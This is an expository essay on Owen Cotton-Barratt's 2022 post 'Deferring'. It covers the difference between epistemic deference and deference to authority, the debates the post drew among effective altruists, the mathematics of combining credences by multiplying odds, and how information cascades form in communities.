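# Owen Cotton-Barratt's "Deferring": when to adopt other people's views, and what that does to a community

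## The two kinds of deferring, and the case for authority

In May 2022 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had moved into research on how to do good, posted a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong about when people should adopt other people's views in place of their own. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) separates going along with people because they know better from going along with them because a formal or social agreement calls for it. He thinks groups need both, and that confusing them causes a lot of harm. Parts of the essay are hard to follow without some idea of who reads those sites.

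Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who ask how to do the most good with the resources they have. Jamil (2026), a supporter, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that EA has tens of thousands of members, who have steered $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. The piece appeared in the newsletter of Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch the movement. Many of these donors rely on evaluators such as GiveWell, which researches charities full-time. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, says the movement's habit of deferring grew out of this reliance, because people joined through organisations that assume charity evaluation is hard and that a typical donor does best to trust a dedicated team. Members publish essays on the EA Forum, vote on them and debate them in the comments. LessWrong is a related site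 for people interested in reasoning well, and much of its discussion is about risks from AI.

Cotton-Barratt knew the movement from working in it. An older biography on the movement's website, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists a doctorate in pure mathematics, work as an academic mathematician and a period as Director of Research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. In *AMA*, a thread where readers could ask him anything, Cotton-Barratt (2020) described much of his research as looking for ways to make good decisions under deep uncertainty. At the time he ran a two-year programme for junior researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He is now a research consultant, and several of the recent papers on Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page are about how AI affects people's ability to form true beliefs.

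Cotton-Barratt claims little originality for the essay. He had heard strong arguments both for and against deferring, and wanted to name the position that combines them. Near the end, he asks whether anyone should defer to him about deferring. He answers that his view deserves some weight because he has thought about the subject for a while, but that people should "not yet" treat him as an authority who could set norms for the community.

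### Reasons for deferring, and questions to defer on

To defer, in Cotton-Barratt's sense, is to adopt someone else's view on a question in preference to your own, or without forming one of your own. Three other terms come up constantly in discussions of the essay. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone 70% sure of rain has a credence of 0.7. An independent impression, as EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines it, is a belief you reach without deferring to what others believe. An all-things-considered view includes that deference. Suppose your own reading leaves you 20% confident that a bridge design is unsafe, and you then learn that several engineers you respect say 60%. Your all-things-considered view might become 50%. Your independent impression is still 20%, and you can keep reporting it as such while you act on the 50%.

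The vocabulary dates from 2008, when a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before factoring in everyone else's views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote much of LessWrong's early material, suggested "independent impression". The line between an impression and a belief is blurrier than the term implies, because most of what people call their own evidence came from others at some point. The EA Forum entry recounts that in 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked how to treat a fact that one person had just looked up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembered looking up long ago. The distinction works best when you apply it to a particular question and a particular group of people whose opinions you are setting aside.

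Cotton-Barratt's main distinction is between two reasons for deferring. In epistemic deferring, you give another person's view more weight than your own because you think they are better placed to know. In deferring to authority, you go along with a view because a social contract requires it. Either kind of deferring can be about what is true or what to do, which gives four cases. The examples come from *Deferring*, with minor details added.

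| | On what is true | On what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Because they know better** | You accept your doctor's word that your condition is a common one | You take the treatment your doctor recommends |
| **Because an agreement requires it** | You join a startup and adopt, at work, the belief that it will succeed | You put up a fire alarm because your boss, your client or the law tells you to; you cut the carrots the way your friend wants while helping to cook |

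In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt describes the startup employee as a less central example and adds that the employee need not fully hold the belief, only act on it during working hours. This comes close to saying that nobody really defers to authority about what is true. Another example in the same footnote is keeping a promise, where the authority is your own past self. A later post, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, adds questions of value, such as whether it is moral to engineer the human germline, which don't fit neatly into either kind of deferring.

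A commenter, HowieL, pointed out that most of the essay's examples of deferring to authority involve acting on someone else's view while keeping your own, so "adopting" a view is the wrong description. This matters because the essay is meant to make room for people who act against their own judgement without giving it up. HowieL also thought "social contract" was too narrow. Suppose several people could each release a piece of risky research, and most think it unwise. If each acts on private judgement, the most optimistic one releases it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A person might hold back for that reason without having agreed to anything. HowieL suggested classifying deferring by whether a person is changing their views or their actions, rather than by their reasons.

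Cotton-Barratt replied that people often defer on decisions for epistemic reasons too, and that he wanted to show how a decision looks different when the reason is authority. He is right about that, I think the table shows, 

and a change in the facts makes it plainer. If you discover that your doctor bought the diploma, your reason for taking the pills disappears. If you discover that your boss knows less about fire alarms than you do, you still have your reason for putting the alarm up. A plain split between views and actions would put the pills and the alarm in one box. HowieL still has the better of the argument over wording, and the definition improves if "going along with" replaces "adopting". Cotton-Barratt's own list of opposites points the same way: the opposite of epistemic deferring is holding your own view, and the opposite of deferring to authority is acting on your own conscience.

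Commenters objected more to the name "deferring to authority" than to its definition. To HowieL it suggested submitting to someone with power over you. Vaidehi Agarwalla proposed "deferring to experts", which Cotton-Barratt rejected because it sounds epistemic. He suggested "delegating choices" instead. HowieL objected that delegating is usually something the authority does. Cotton-Barratt half agreed, but gave an example in favour of the phrase. A boss has given a subordinate a decision to make, disagrees with the result and could overrule it, but lets it stand. The boss has delegated a choice, while calling this "deferring to authority" is a stretch. The example partly persuaded HowieL, and Agarwalla suggested editing the post to mention the alternative, but the post kept its original term.

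Philosophers have made both distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts a theoretical authority, such as a doctor whose diagnosis gives you a reason to believe something, with a practical authority, whose directives give you reasons to act. On most accounts, you have a reason to comply with such a directive because the right person issued it, regardless of its content. The philosopher Joseph Raz adds that the directive replaces some of your own reasons, within limits. A manager's instruction can set aside your opinion that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not your objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. This fits the carrots example rather well, and it gives Cotton-Barratt's "social contract" a limit that his essay leaves vague.

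In *Why You Ought to Defer*, a paper about moral testimony from members of marginalised groups, Pearlman and Williams draw a distinction similar to the one HowieL prefers. They call believing someone out of trust "epistemic deference" and acting on what someone tells you "actional deference". In one of their cases, you are playing a game where you must disarm a digital bomb and only your teammates can see the manual. They have often misled you by missing details. With two seconds left, they tell you to press the red button. You can press it without believing them. No contract binds you, and you rely on your teammates because they can see the manual. The case therefore belongs with the doctor's treatment in the table, except that you never come to believe the advice is right.

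"Deferring" is also loose about how far a person moves. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, had urged people who give a date for transformative AI to name whose estimate they are using. Aaron Mai replied that deferring could mean adopting another person's credence, moving towards it, or treating it as evidence for or against the claim. These can pull in opposite directions. Say you are 90% confident of something and a colleague reports 70%. If you adopt the colleague's credence you drop to 70%. If you move halfway you land on 80%. But the colleague does lean towards the claim, and if that lean rests on evidence you have not seen, you should become more confident. Mai mentions a model in which you multiply the two sets of odds. Here that means 9 to 1 times 7 to 3, which is 21 to 1, or about 95%. (The sum works if your colleague began at even odds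 and the two of you hold separate evidence.)

In a comment on *Deferring*, Emrik gives a sharper example. Suppose you hold odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a claim, and someone else holds 1 to 2, so they think it's probably false. You know that they started at 1 to 6, so what they learned tripled their odds. If you can use the same evidence, your odds should rise to 6 to 1, even though the other person disagrees with you. Splitting the difference would have lowered your odds. To update this way, you need to know where the other person started, which people rarely volunteer.

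Mai at first presented outright adoption as the meaning in formal epistemology, but later added a note doubting this. Clarke agreed that the community's usage was unclear and thought the Forum's own definition was closest to treating a view as evidence. That definition, in EA Forum's *Epistemic deference*, covers any updating on what others appear to believe, even when their reasons don't persuade you. Cotton-Barratt's definition is narrower and requires giving someone more weight than yourself, which would put you below 80% in the example with the colleague. He calls anything weaker partial deferring. His example is a person choosing between two jobs, whose friends and family overwhelmingly favour the one the person thinks is worse. Their opinion might decide the matter if the person found the jobs nearly equal, but it would not overturn a clear preference.

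### The argument for authority in EA

The most contested passage of the essay is about jobs and organisations. Cotton-Barratt thinks people in EA are too reluctant to ask others to defer to their authority, and his argument starts from the size of the projects they hope to carry out. Everyone on a large software project can't be expected to agree about the top-level design, so the work goes better if someone can settle it and the rest build on it, even if they privately disagree. Militaries depend on this kind of deference, and so do most projects, especially large ones.

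This much is fairly safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar case for states: large groups face problems that need a coordinated response, their members disagree about what to do, and coordinating is difficult unless somebody can issue directives. Some anarchist philosophers reply that political authority shuts out better solutions. This objection has less force against an employer, since a person can refuse a job far more easily than a country. David Hume compared the citizen who supposedly consents to the state by staying in it to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. An employee who dislikes the agenda has better options, and Cotton-Barratt relies on this when he writes that deciding whether to defer to authority is often just deciding whether you want to be part of the contract.

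Cotton-Barratt then argues that because EA celebrates people who think for themselves and act on their own conscience, asking for obedience feels like a betrayal of its values. People still need to coordinate, though, and he predicts that without authority they will do it by pressing one another to hold the same beliefs. If everyone at an organisation sincerely believes that its agenda is the best one available, nobody has to give an order. Elsewhere he imagines leaders warning that a colleague who seems not to share some belief could unsettle the whole team. But he names no organisation where this happened, and a group without much authority has other options. It can hire people who already agree, or win them over with arguments. It can also stay small, which he does consider, but he sees a drawback in a community where "nobody can make bets which involve coordinating more than 6 people".

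Cotton-Barratt argues that pressure to share beliefs coordinates people less well than authority and does more damage to their thinking. A footnote substantially qualifies the claim about coordination. It compares pressure alone with pressure and authority together, and prefers the combination. He grants that shared belief might further help a group that already uses authority well to coordinate, but guesses that the gain would not outweigh the damage to people's thinking. The footnote never compares authority alone with pressure alone, which is the comparison in the main text. His case for authority without pressure therefore depends almost entirely on how much damage the pressure does. A reader who thought the damage slight could accept what the footnote says about coordination and conclude that EA should have both.

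He concludes from these claims that more people should take jobs in the spirit of helping with an agenda that others are steering, without being wholly convinced by it. They would keep their own opinions, take professional pride in the work and stay alert for jobs that fit their goals better. He does not want every job in EA to be like this, and he sees it as a strength of the movement that some jobs leave people a lot of room to follow their own conscience.

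### "Obey your leaders"

The day after posting, Cotton-Barratt noticed downvotes and asked why. Michael Plant, who gave the bluntest answer, had found the post "tone-deaf, indeed chilling" in the circumstances of 2022. A lot of money was arriving in EA. Its central organisations seemed to Plant to be pushing longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and steering contact with wealthy donors through one organisation. Combined with a post telling people to defer to authority, this sounded to him like "join our elite society, see the truth, obey your leaders".

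Cotton-Barratt answered that this was what he feared, and that he had separated the two kinds of deferring to prevent it. By authority he meant authority within a domain, such as a project, which doesn't imply that the person in charge knows a lot. He wanted more of some kinds of deferring and less of others, and perhaps slightly less overall. Plant found this reassuring but said the post had not conveyed it. One reader who shared some of Plant's worry about longtermism had not got that impression from the post, and another called Plant's summary a straw man. The second reader has a point, since the essay never tells people to obey the movement's leaders in general. But Plant is inside the movement and still read it that way, which makes HowieL's complaint about the name look stronger.

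Plant's further worry is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding. He reported that when he talks to people in EA about how to measure wellbeing, they often say that his argument seems plausible and that they can think of no objection, but that they will defer to GiveWell anyway. This is one person's experience, but it fits Joey's description, a few weeks later, of highly involved members who still defer on which cause to support or which career to choose without having looked into it. The argument for authority does not justify this, because GiveWell has no authority over what anyone believes about wellbeing. The only possible ground for deferring is that GiveWell knows better, and for that the listener would need some reason to think it had already weighed Plant's argument. A donor with one free evening may reasonably bet that it has, but that is a poor reply to someone who is offering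 the argument in person.

Agarwalla objected that Cotton-Barratt had not specified how many people should work on agendas they doubted, whether 20% or 50%, or whether these should be only junior staff in non-technical roles or managers as well. Agarwalla could accept a junior operations worker at an AI organisation who was not fully convinced by its research agenda, but was much less comfortable with this among people at the core of the community, and least comfortable with it among those in "meta" work, whose job is to build the movement.

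Cotton-Barratt said that junior operations staff barely need to believe in the research agenda. He said that senior technical staff who think a different agenda slightly more valuable, or who want to go about things slightly differently, should not have to choose between adopting the party line and finding another employer. He thought Agarwalla was too strict about meta work, because people who organise a large event have to delegate tasks among themselves. He was uneasy about deferring in meta work without "high bandwidth" and without everyone understanding that it was happening. Bandwidth is his word for how much information and context can pass between the two people. For example, reading an article and carrying out its plan is low-bandwidth, while questioning its author for three hours is high-bandwidth.

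These replies make clear which roles he had in mind, but not how many people. They also make the proposal more modest, since a senior researcher who would have ranked the agendas a little differently is in the same position as most employees. Agarwalla added that senior people would more likely join for the colleagues, because they didn't want to found an organisation, or because they trusted the leaders' judgement, and that it was hard to imagine authority being anyone's motive. That seems right about why people join, but it is less of an objection to their deferring to authority once they are there and the group has to pick one plan.

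*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, links to *Deferring*. Its author was about to join a safety team at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The job was much like the ones Cotton-Barratt recommends. The author writes that unless you are quite senior, most of your impact will come from speeding up an existing agenda, which is great if the agenda is a good one. But the essay does not use the argument for authority to defend taking such a job. It mentions deferring only once, as a danger. The author writes that a new employee's views will drift towards those of the people around them, and that there is some risk of "overly deferring to the views of your seniors". The author expects this to happen slowly, in ways the employee might not notice at the time.

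## When one person should defer, and what it costs

Cotton-Barratt argues for epistemic deferring on the grounds that, on most questions, you can find a person, an institution or a group whose judgement would be better than yours if they had the facts you have. Deferring to them is right to the extent that you want an accurate judgement above all else and are willing to make the effort to find out what the better judgement is. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers to research on AI risk, adds in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that people have little choice but to defer, because they can become experts on almost any small set of questions but not on most of the ones they care about, which might include vaccines, tariffs and a fair price for a bike.

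The conditions often hold only in part, and Cotton-Barratt then recommends deferring in part. This makes sense for the condition about cost. In his example of the two jobs, friends and family can say only roughly what they would think if they knew the jobs well, so their opinion should have some weight but not decide the matter. It makes less sense for the condition about accuracy. A chess student who wants to improve has a reason to choose a move before looking at the coach's answer, but wanting to learn doesn't make the coach any less likely to be right. The student should put off deferring, or play the weaker move for practice, but has no reason to only half-believe the coach.

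### How deferring goes wrong

The obvious mistake in deferring is to choose the wrong person. In epistemic deferring, you mistake a non-expert for an expert. In deferring to authority, you join an arrangement you would be better off leaving. Telling who knows a subject usually takes some knowledge of it, though outsiders can make a few checks. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Following the genetic arguments would take a lot of work, but it takes much less to notice that an expert makes visible errors, has a record of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong, or has fake credentials.

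Deferring to someone with better judgment can still lead to a worse decision if the two of you can't communicate enough detail. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of Sarah, who may do worse by deferring to Aditi even though Aditi would make a better decision than she would. Sarah may be unable to convey enough of the context, or the right decision may involve more detail than Aditi can convey back. This problem arises more with decisions than with questions of fact, because good decisions often depend on particulars. In the extreme case, Sarah never talks to Aditi, but reads an article by her and does what she imagines Aditi would say. Aditi then knows none of the facts of Sarah's situation, and the case for deferring depended on her knowing them.

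Denise Melchin describes the result in *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020). Around 2015, people in EA began saying that the movement was short of talent, and Melchin, then a mathematics student, assumed she would get a job at an EA organisation. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, advised readers in writing to keep their options open and have back-up plans, but Melchin paid more attention to the version going round the community. EA's advice to take more risks also suited well-credentialed graduates without responsibilities, while Melchin had dependents and, by her own account, weak credentials. In the year after her last internship, she applied for about seven jobs, all at EA organisations, and got none. She started what she calls a "real job" almost three years after graduating. Deference was not the only cause, since one organisation offered her a trial but could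 not provide a visa. But seven applications is very few, and she would probably have made more if she had relied on her own sense of the job market.

Deferring can also slow learning. When you act on your own picture of how something works, you can see from the results where it is wrong, but acting on somebody else's leaves yours untested. A commenter on Melchin's essay wrote that "you don't train good judgement by always blindly deferring". Melchin had come away from the community with the message that her judgement was not to be trusted, and applied it even to ordinary career choices where little could go wrong.

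Cotton-Barratt allows exceptions. Deferring helps when you are new to an area, especially when the advice is about what to pay attention to. If you think some aspect of the work is unimportant, you won't look at it, so you won't find out that it matters. Deferring is also better for learning when you can communicate in more depth with the other person, because you can ask how they reached their view.

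Deferring can also go wrong when you forget that a belief came from someone else. You start to build your own thinking on it, and you may not notice when you know enough to stop deferring. Confusing the two kinds of deferring causes similar problems. For example, a boss asks the team to work on the assumption that a product will sell, and after a few months an employee believes it will. This mistake is easy to make because the boss often does know more about what needs doing. Status also leads to a version of this confusion. A junior person adopts a senior person's opinion to win approval, the senior person takes the agreement as a sign of good judgement, and both can tell themselves that the junior was learning from someone better informed.

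Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to say when you are deferring, for example by telling your boss that you are doing the task as instructed but think another approach looks better. The boss may just say "cool", or may realise that you can't do the job well without understanding the reason for the instructions. This works only if you know that you are deferring. According to *Tools for deferring gracefully*, you may be deferring if you associate the idea with a particular person, can't recall the arguments for it or think of anything that would change your mind, or feel nervous about saying the opposite.

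### What a borrowed conclusion leaves out

A careful person could avoid most of the failures Cotton-Barratt describes. Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (TsviBT, 2023) is more pessimistic. It begins with a problem that remains even when you choose the right person to defer to and remember that you are deferring. You adopt the conclusion without the detailed thinking that produced it, so it can't guide your actions well and you can't update it correctly when you learn something new.

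Suppose a friend who has studied a charity tells you it is the best place for your money, and the charity then doubles its budget. Your friend knows that their estimate came from a small programme in two districts, so they lower it. You have only the conclusion, so you can't tell whether the news is good, bad or irrelevant. You could ask your friend, but you would first have to suspect that a bigger budget might matter.

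Benson-Tilsen thinks deferring also weakens motivation. Acting on a plan is discouraging when you can't see why it is good, and gathering information is less useful if you are going to defer whatever you find. People also defer to beliefs that nobody holds, because they guess what belief would explain an admired person's actions and then adopt it. But the person may have acted to keep up appearances or out of unexamined habit. For example, a researcher who stays at an organisation because of a visa may convince several juniors that its research plan is sound.

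When a commenter on the EA Forum called epistemic deference "obviously parasitic", Benson-Tilsen replied that most of what people do is deferring of one sort or another, and appropriately so. In a later reply, he agreed that "defer less" is good advice for people in EA. His essay recommends giving substantial weight to what you expect from the facts you can see with your own eyes, rather than simply deferring less.

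On LessWrong, a commenter on *Dangers of deference* objected that delegating your beliefs brings massive gains in efficiency, and probably in correctness, provided you delegate to mainstream thinkers and not to contrarians. That is a fair reply for someone who only needs an answer, which is the person Cotton-Barratt's two conditions describe, but it doesn't help someone who has to build on the answer. Another commenter suggested that such people defer about what is worth investigating, and then investigate it using their own judgement. This keeps most of the benefit, because they still look into an expert's surprising views, but few people have time to do it for more than a handful of questions.

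### When to defer

Cotton-Barratt names four situations in which he thinks epistemic deferring is desirable:

- You are early in learning a subject that has something like agreed measures of progress, such as a subfield of chemistry or riding a unicycle. Ideally you assume that what you hear is correct while staying intensely curious about why.
- A good answer matters a fair amount compared with the cost of working out how to defer. In addition, either you don't hope to master the topic or working on it yourself would teach you little.
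- A good answer matters a lot even compared with the cost of finding out thoroughly how to defer. This is sometimes cheap, as when experts publish good estimates of the number you want. For a decision, it often means long conversations about your situation.
- You intend to defer only a little.

He excludes from the first situation any field that has no such measures yet. One of these is cause prioritisation, the work of deciding which of the world's problems most deserve money and effort. He says he feels more confused about the right advice there, although hearing existing ideas certainly seems helpful. His doubt is well placed, because a beginner who follows bad advice about whether to work on malaria or on the far future may never find out that it was bad, unlike a beginner learning to ride a unicycle. This gap in his advice is awkward, since which cause to support is one of the main questions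 that people in EA defer on.

Emrik, who commented on several of these posts, argues that whether someone should defer depends on their role. Someone who allocates money, such as a donor, needs accurate beliefs and should defer readily to anyone likely to be better informed. But someone looking for new ideas, such as a researcher, should partly avoid believing what everyone else believes, because the community gains more when people explore different ideas. On this view, Cotton-Barratt's condition about accuracy fails for people looking for new ideas.

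### Savoie and Schubert

In June 2022, a few weeks after Cotton-Barratt's essay, Joey Savoie argued that people should defer less as they learn more. Someone who has never looked under the bonnet of a car should trust the mechanic, but a hobbyist with thousands of hours of practice may know more than the local mechanic about a rare engine. Savoie applies this to two donors. John has read one book about EA, doesn't plan to learn much more, and gives 10% of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends. Savoie thinks he has made the ideal choice. Sally has spent years in the movement, works at an EA organisation, and knows of some unusual opportunities. She spends several dozen hours looking into a couple of them, but then splits her donation between the movement's grantmaking funds because the full-time grantmakers have more experience. Savoie considers her deference a real loss.

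The example is convincing mainly because Sally knows about opportunities that most people in EA don't. If her years in the movement had taught her only what the grantmakers already knew, she would have lost little accuracy by deferring to them. Savoie's other reason is that the choice depends on values. GiveWell can say with some confidence which charities save lives cheaply, but it is far less sure how to weigh extra income against lives saved, so its opinion on that question deserves less deference. Savoie also includes a table of which questions to investigate at each level of experience, and advises even people who have worked full-time in EA for years to defer on narrow comparisons, such as which of two malaria charities is better, and to focus on the biggest weaknesses in the movement's views.

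Stefan Schubert, commenting on Joey's post, thought that many people in EA defer too little. He argued that when you weigh up the effects of an action, you should generally give other people's beliefs the same weight as your own. He thought most people give their own beliefs far too much weight, and that people in EA have moved away from this habit but probably not far enough. As examples, he gave Forum users who criticise longstanding EA practices without considering that very smart people may already have thought about the issue at length. He conceded that anyone who found the criticisms convincing wouldn't see them as a failure to defer.

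Experiments support Schubert about people in general. In a typical one, participants estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser was described neutrally, and 48% when the adviser was described as good. Giving both estimates equal weight would mean moving 50%, and a good adviser might well deserve more.

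Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, compared people's choices with the best possible use of the information they had. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, and then gave a final answer. People gave their own judgement too much weight even when the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were, and they fell furthest short of the best possible use when the adviser was good. But this task had a right answer, which participants saw a moment later. We can't tell from either study whether people in EA, whom Savoie and Schubert both describe as unusually willing to defer, still defer too little about which causes matter.

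Joey replied that hours of thought are a weaker sign of reliability than Schubert implied, because a research institute may hire people who already share its assumptions, and because people often assume that somebody has examined a question far more carefully than anyone has. He added that experienced people had advised against founding several organisations that turned out very valuable, including his own Charity Entrepreneurship and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. The sceptics may not have foreseen that, but if the example supports either side, it now supports Schubert's. Schubert had already complained that such anecdotes rarely show what part deference played.

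### Averaging credences and multiplying odds

Emrik objected to Schubert on mathematical grounds. People usually take equal weighting to mean averaging, but averaging moves your belief in the wrong direction in Emrik's earlier example, where someone doubts a claim and still gives you a reason to believe it more. Separating what people believed at the start from what they have learned since helps show when multiplying odds, as in the model Aaron Mai mentioned, works better.

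Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so 80% is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then takes a simple form:

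new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose you and your friend both start out 50% confident in a claim, which is odds of 1 to 1. You look into it and reach 90%, or 9 to 1, so your evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. Your friend looks at separate evidence and reaches 80%, or 4 to 1, so theirs has a ratio of 4. Someone who had seen all the evidence would multiply the two ratios and get 36 to 1, or about 97%. If you average your two probabilities instead, you get 85%, so learning that your friend found more evidence for your view makes you less confident in it.

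Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend multiplying as a rule of thumb. They borrow a case in which a doctor is 97% confident of a dose and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96%. The first doctor should become more confident, but averaging would lower the figure. They also point out that you can treat two people equally without averaging. Multiplying treats them equally too, since 9 times 4 equals 4 times 9. Emrik's objection therefore defeats averaging but not Schubert's main claim, because you can refuse to favour your own opinion and still end up more confident than either of you was.

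If you and your friend have seen some of the same evidence, multiplying your odds counts it twice. Say you both read a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. You have to divide by 3 once, so odds of 36 to 1 become 12 to 1, or about 92%. If you have seen everything your friend has and more, you divide by the whole of their 4 and stay at 90%, because you learn nothing new from their opinion. Your friend, however, should move to 90%. Easwaran and colleagues describe this as treating someone as an expert, and it is the clearest case for deferring completely. If you have both seen exactly the same evidence but read it differently, neither of you has extra evidence to add, and something near 85% is reasonable.

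The same correction applies when people share a starting point. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, friends in Southern California know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. One who reports an 80% chance of sun on Saturday has added nothing. If two friends each look up separate information and reach 90%, or 9 to 1, multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, but this counts their shared starting odds of 4 to 1 twice. Dividing by 4 leaves about 20 to 1, or 95%.

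Multiplying can also give the wrong forecast. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) imagine two people who start with no idea how biased a coin is and each privately flip it 20 times. If they report how likely they think each possible bias is, multiplying gives exactly what one person would believe after seeing all 40 flips, but this fails if they report only the chance that the next flip lands heads. Suppose each of them saw 15 heads. Each then puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about 73%, and multiplying their odds gives 88%, but someone who had seen all 40 flips would say 74%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a slightly adjusted average gives the right answer for this kind of question.

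## What happens when a whole community defers

The doctor, the mechanic and the charity evaluator in the examples so far had all looked into the question themselves, which is often not true of the people others defer to within a community. Cotton-Barratt uses "social deferring" for cases where everyone involved belongs to the same group and the people being deferred to took much of their own view from someone else. *Deferring* describes four problems this can cause.

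One problem is that people at the end of a long chain of deference have little bandwidth to the source. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a question, a colleague reads the report, a local organiser hears the colleague give a talk, and a student asks the organiser what to work on. The student can't learn the researcher's assumptions from the organiser, who never heard them. The student also can't tell how many people reached the view independently. If six members give the same answer, each may have worked it out, or five may have deferred to the sixth. And if the researcher finds a mistake, the news may take months to reach the student, who meanwhile passes the old conclusion on to newcomers.

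The remaining problem is that the group may expect its members to hold the view. People may then adopt the belief, or appear to, in order to belong, even if nobody in the chain thinks that anyone else knows better. Correcting the belief has little effect in this case, because people didn't hold it on the basis of evidence.

Cotton-Barratt thinks a community needs chains of deferral, because there are too many fields for anyone to know even who the experts are in each. But he wants people to be wary of these chains and to favour arrangements that do less harm.

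### Counting one report three times

A commenter, Caleb, illustrated the problem of independence with an imaginary conversation. Jemima announces that people whose names start with J are generally very clever. Mark is a bit confused but goes along with it, since Jemima has more experience of having such a name. Mary finds the claim odd but accepts it, because two people already believe it and she is only one person. Bill then gives in too, because he treats the three believers as three pieces of evidence, although all their beliefs rest on Jemima's experience.

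Suppose Bill started at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and treats each of the three reports as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. He multiplies by 3 three times and gets 27 to 4, or about 87%. But Mark and Mary were only repeating Jemima, so he should have multiplied once. That gives 3 to 4, or about 43%, which means he should still think the claim is more likely false than true. If the next person also starts at 20% and makes the same mistake, they will count four believers and reach about 95%.

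It was reasonable for Mark to defer to Jemima. The trouble began when he said "that seems right", which sounds like his own judgement. Caleb doubted that people often have this exact conversation, but described doing something similar by adding up the beliefs of the people in the room to make progress on a confusing question. Caleb now tries to find out first how much those people are deferring to one another, or to someone else they all follow. Another commenter observed that this makes popular opinions hard to change, even among experts, so the majority may not shift until the evidence is overwhelming.

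Cotton-Barratt replied that double counting was worrying, but that he thought it less damaging overall than deferring that interferes with how people form beliefs, or than confusion between the two kinds of deferring. Caleb roughly agreed. Neither gave much of an argument, and the ranking is hard to check because these problems make one another worse. Mary can find out that Mark got an idea from Jemima by asking him, as long as he remembers. If he has forgotten, he will honestly tell her the view is his own, and she will count it twice however careful she is. This somewhat supports Cotton-Barratt's ranking, because double counting is much easier to repair in a group whose members know where their beliefs came from.

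### How careful people can all be wrong

Bill makes a mistake in his arithmetic, but economists have found that a group can go wrong in a similar way even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined people in a queue who decide one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a new variety of corn. At the start, it is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person sees what everyone ahead of them chose and gets a private signal, a hint that only they can see and that is right more often than not.

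Say the signals are right 70% of the time. Ann goes first and has only her signal, so she follows it. Bob can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose Ann and Bob have both adopted, and it is Carol's turn. She knows that Ann's signal was favourable. Bob's probably was too, though he may have had an unfavourable one and tossed a coin. Together their choices give her odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of adopting. An unfavourable signal would count 7 to 3 against, which still leaves her at about 1.3 to 1 in favour, so Carol adopts whatever her signal is. Dan, who comes next, realises this and learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he adopts as well, and so does everyone after him.

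This is an information cascade. It begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information. If Ann and Bob had chosen differently from each other, their signals would have cancelled out, and the process would have started again with Carol in Ann's position.

After two people, the queue has a 59.5% chance of having locked onto the right choice, a 19.5% chance of having locked onto the wrong one, and a 21% chance of still being open. Each further pair splits the open cases in the same proportions, so about 75% of queues eventually settle on the right answer and 25% on the wrong one. A person who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching a thousand predecessors lowers the chance of error by about five percentage points.

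Together, the people in the queue have far more information than this. If eleven people voted according to their own signals, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time. With 101 people, it would be wrong less than once in ten thousand votes. In the cascade, nearly all those signals stay private, and the outcome depends on who goes first. Two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones can lead everyone to adopt, while the same four signals in the opposite order can lead everyone to reject.

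Greater expertise at the front of the queue can make things worse. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe a case where Ann's signal is slightly better than everyone else's. Bob then has a reason to copy her even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everyone behind him. If her signal is right 71% of the time, so is the whole queue, compared with 75% if she were no better informed than the rest. They mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

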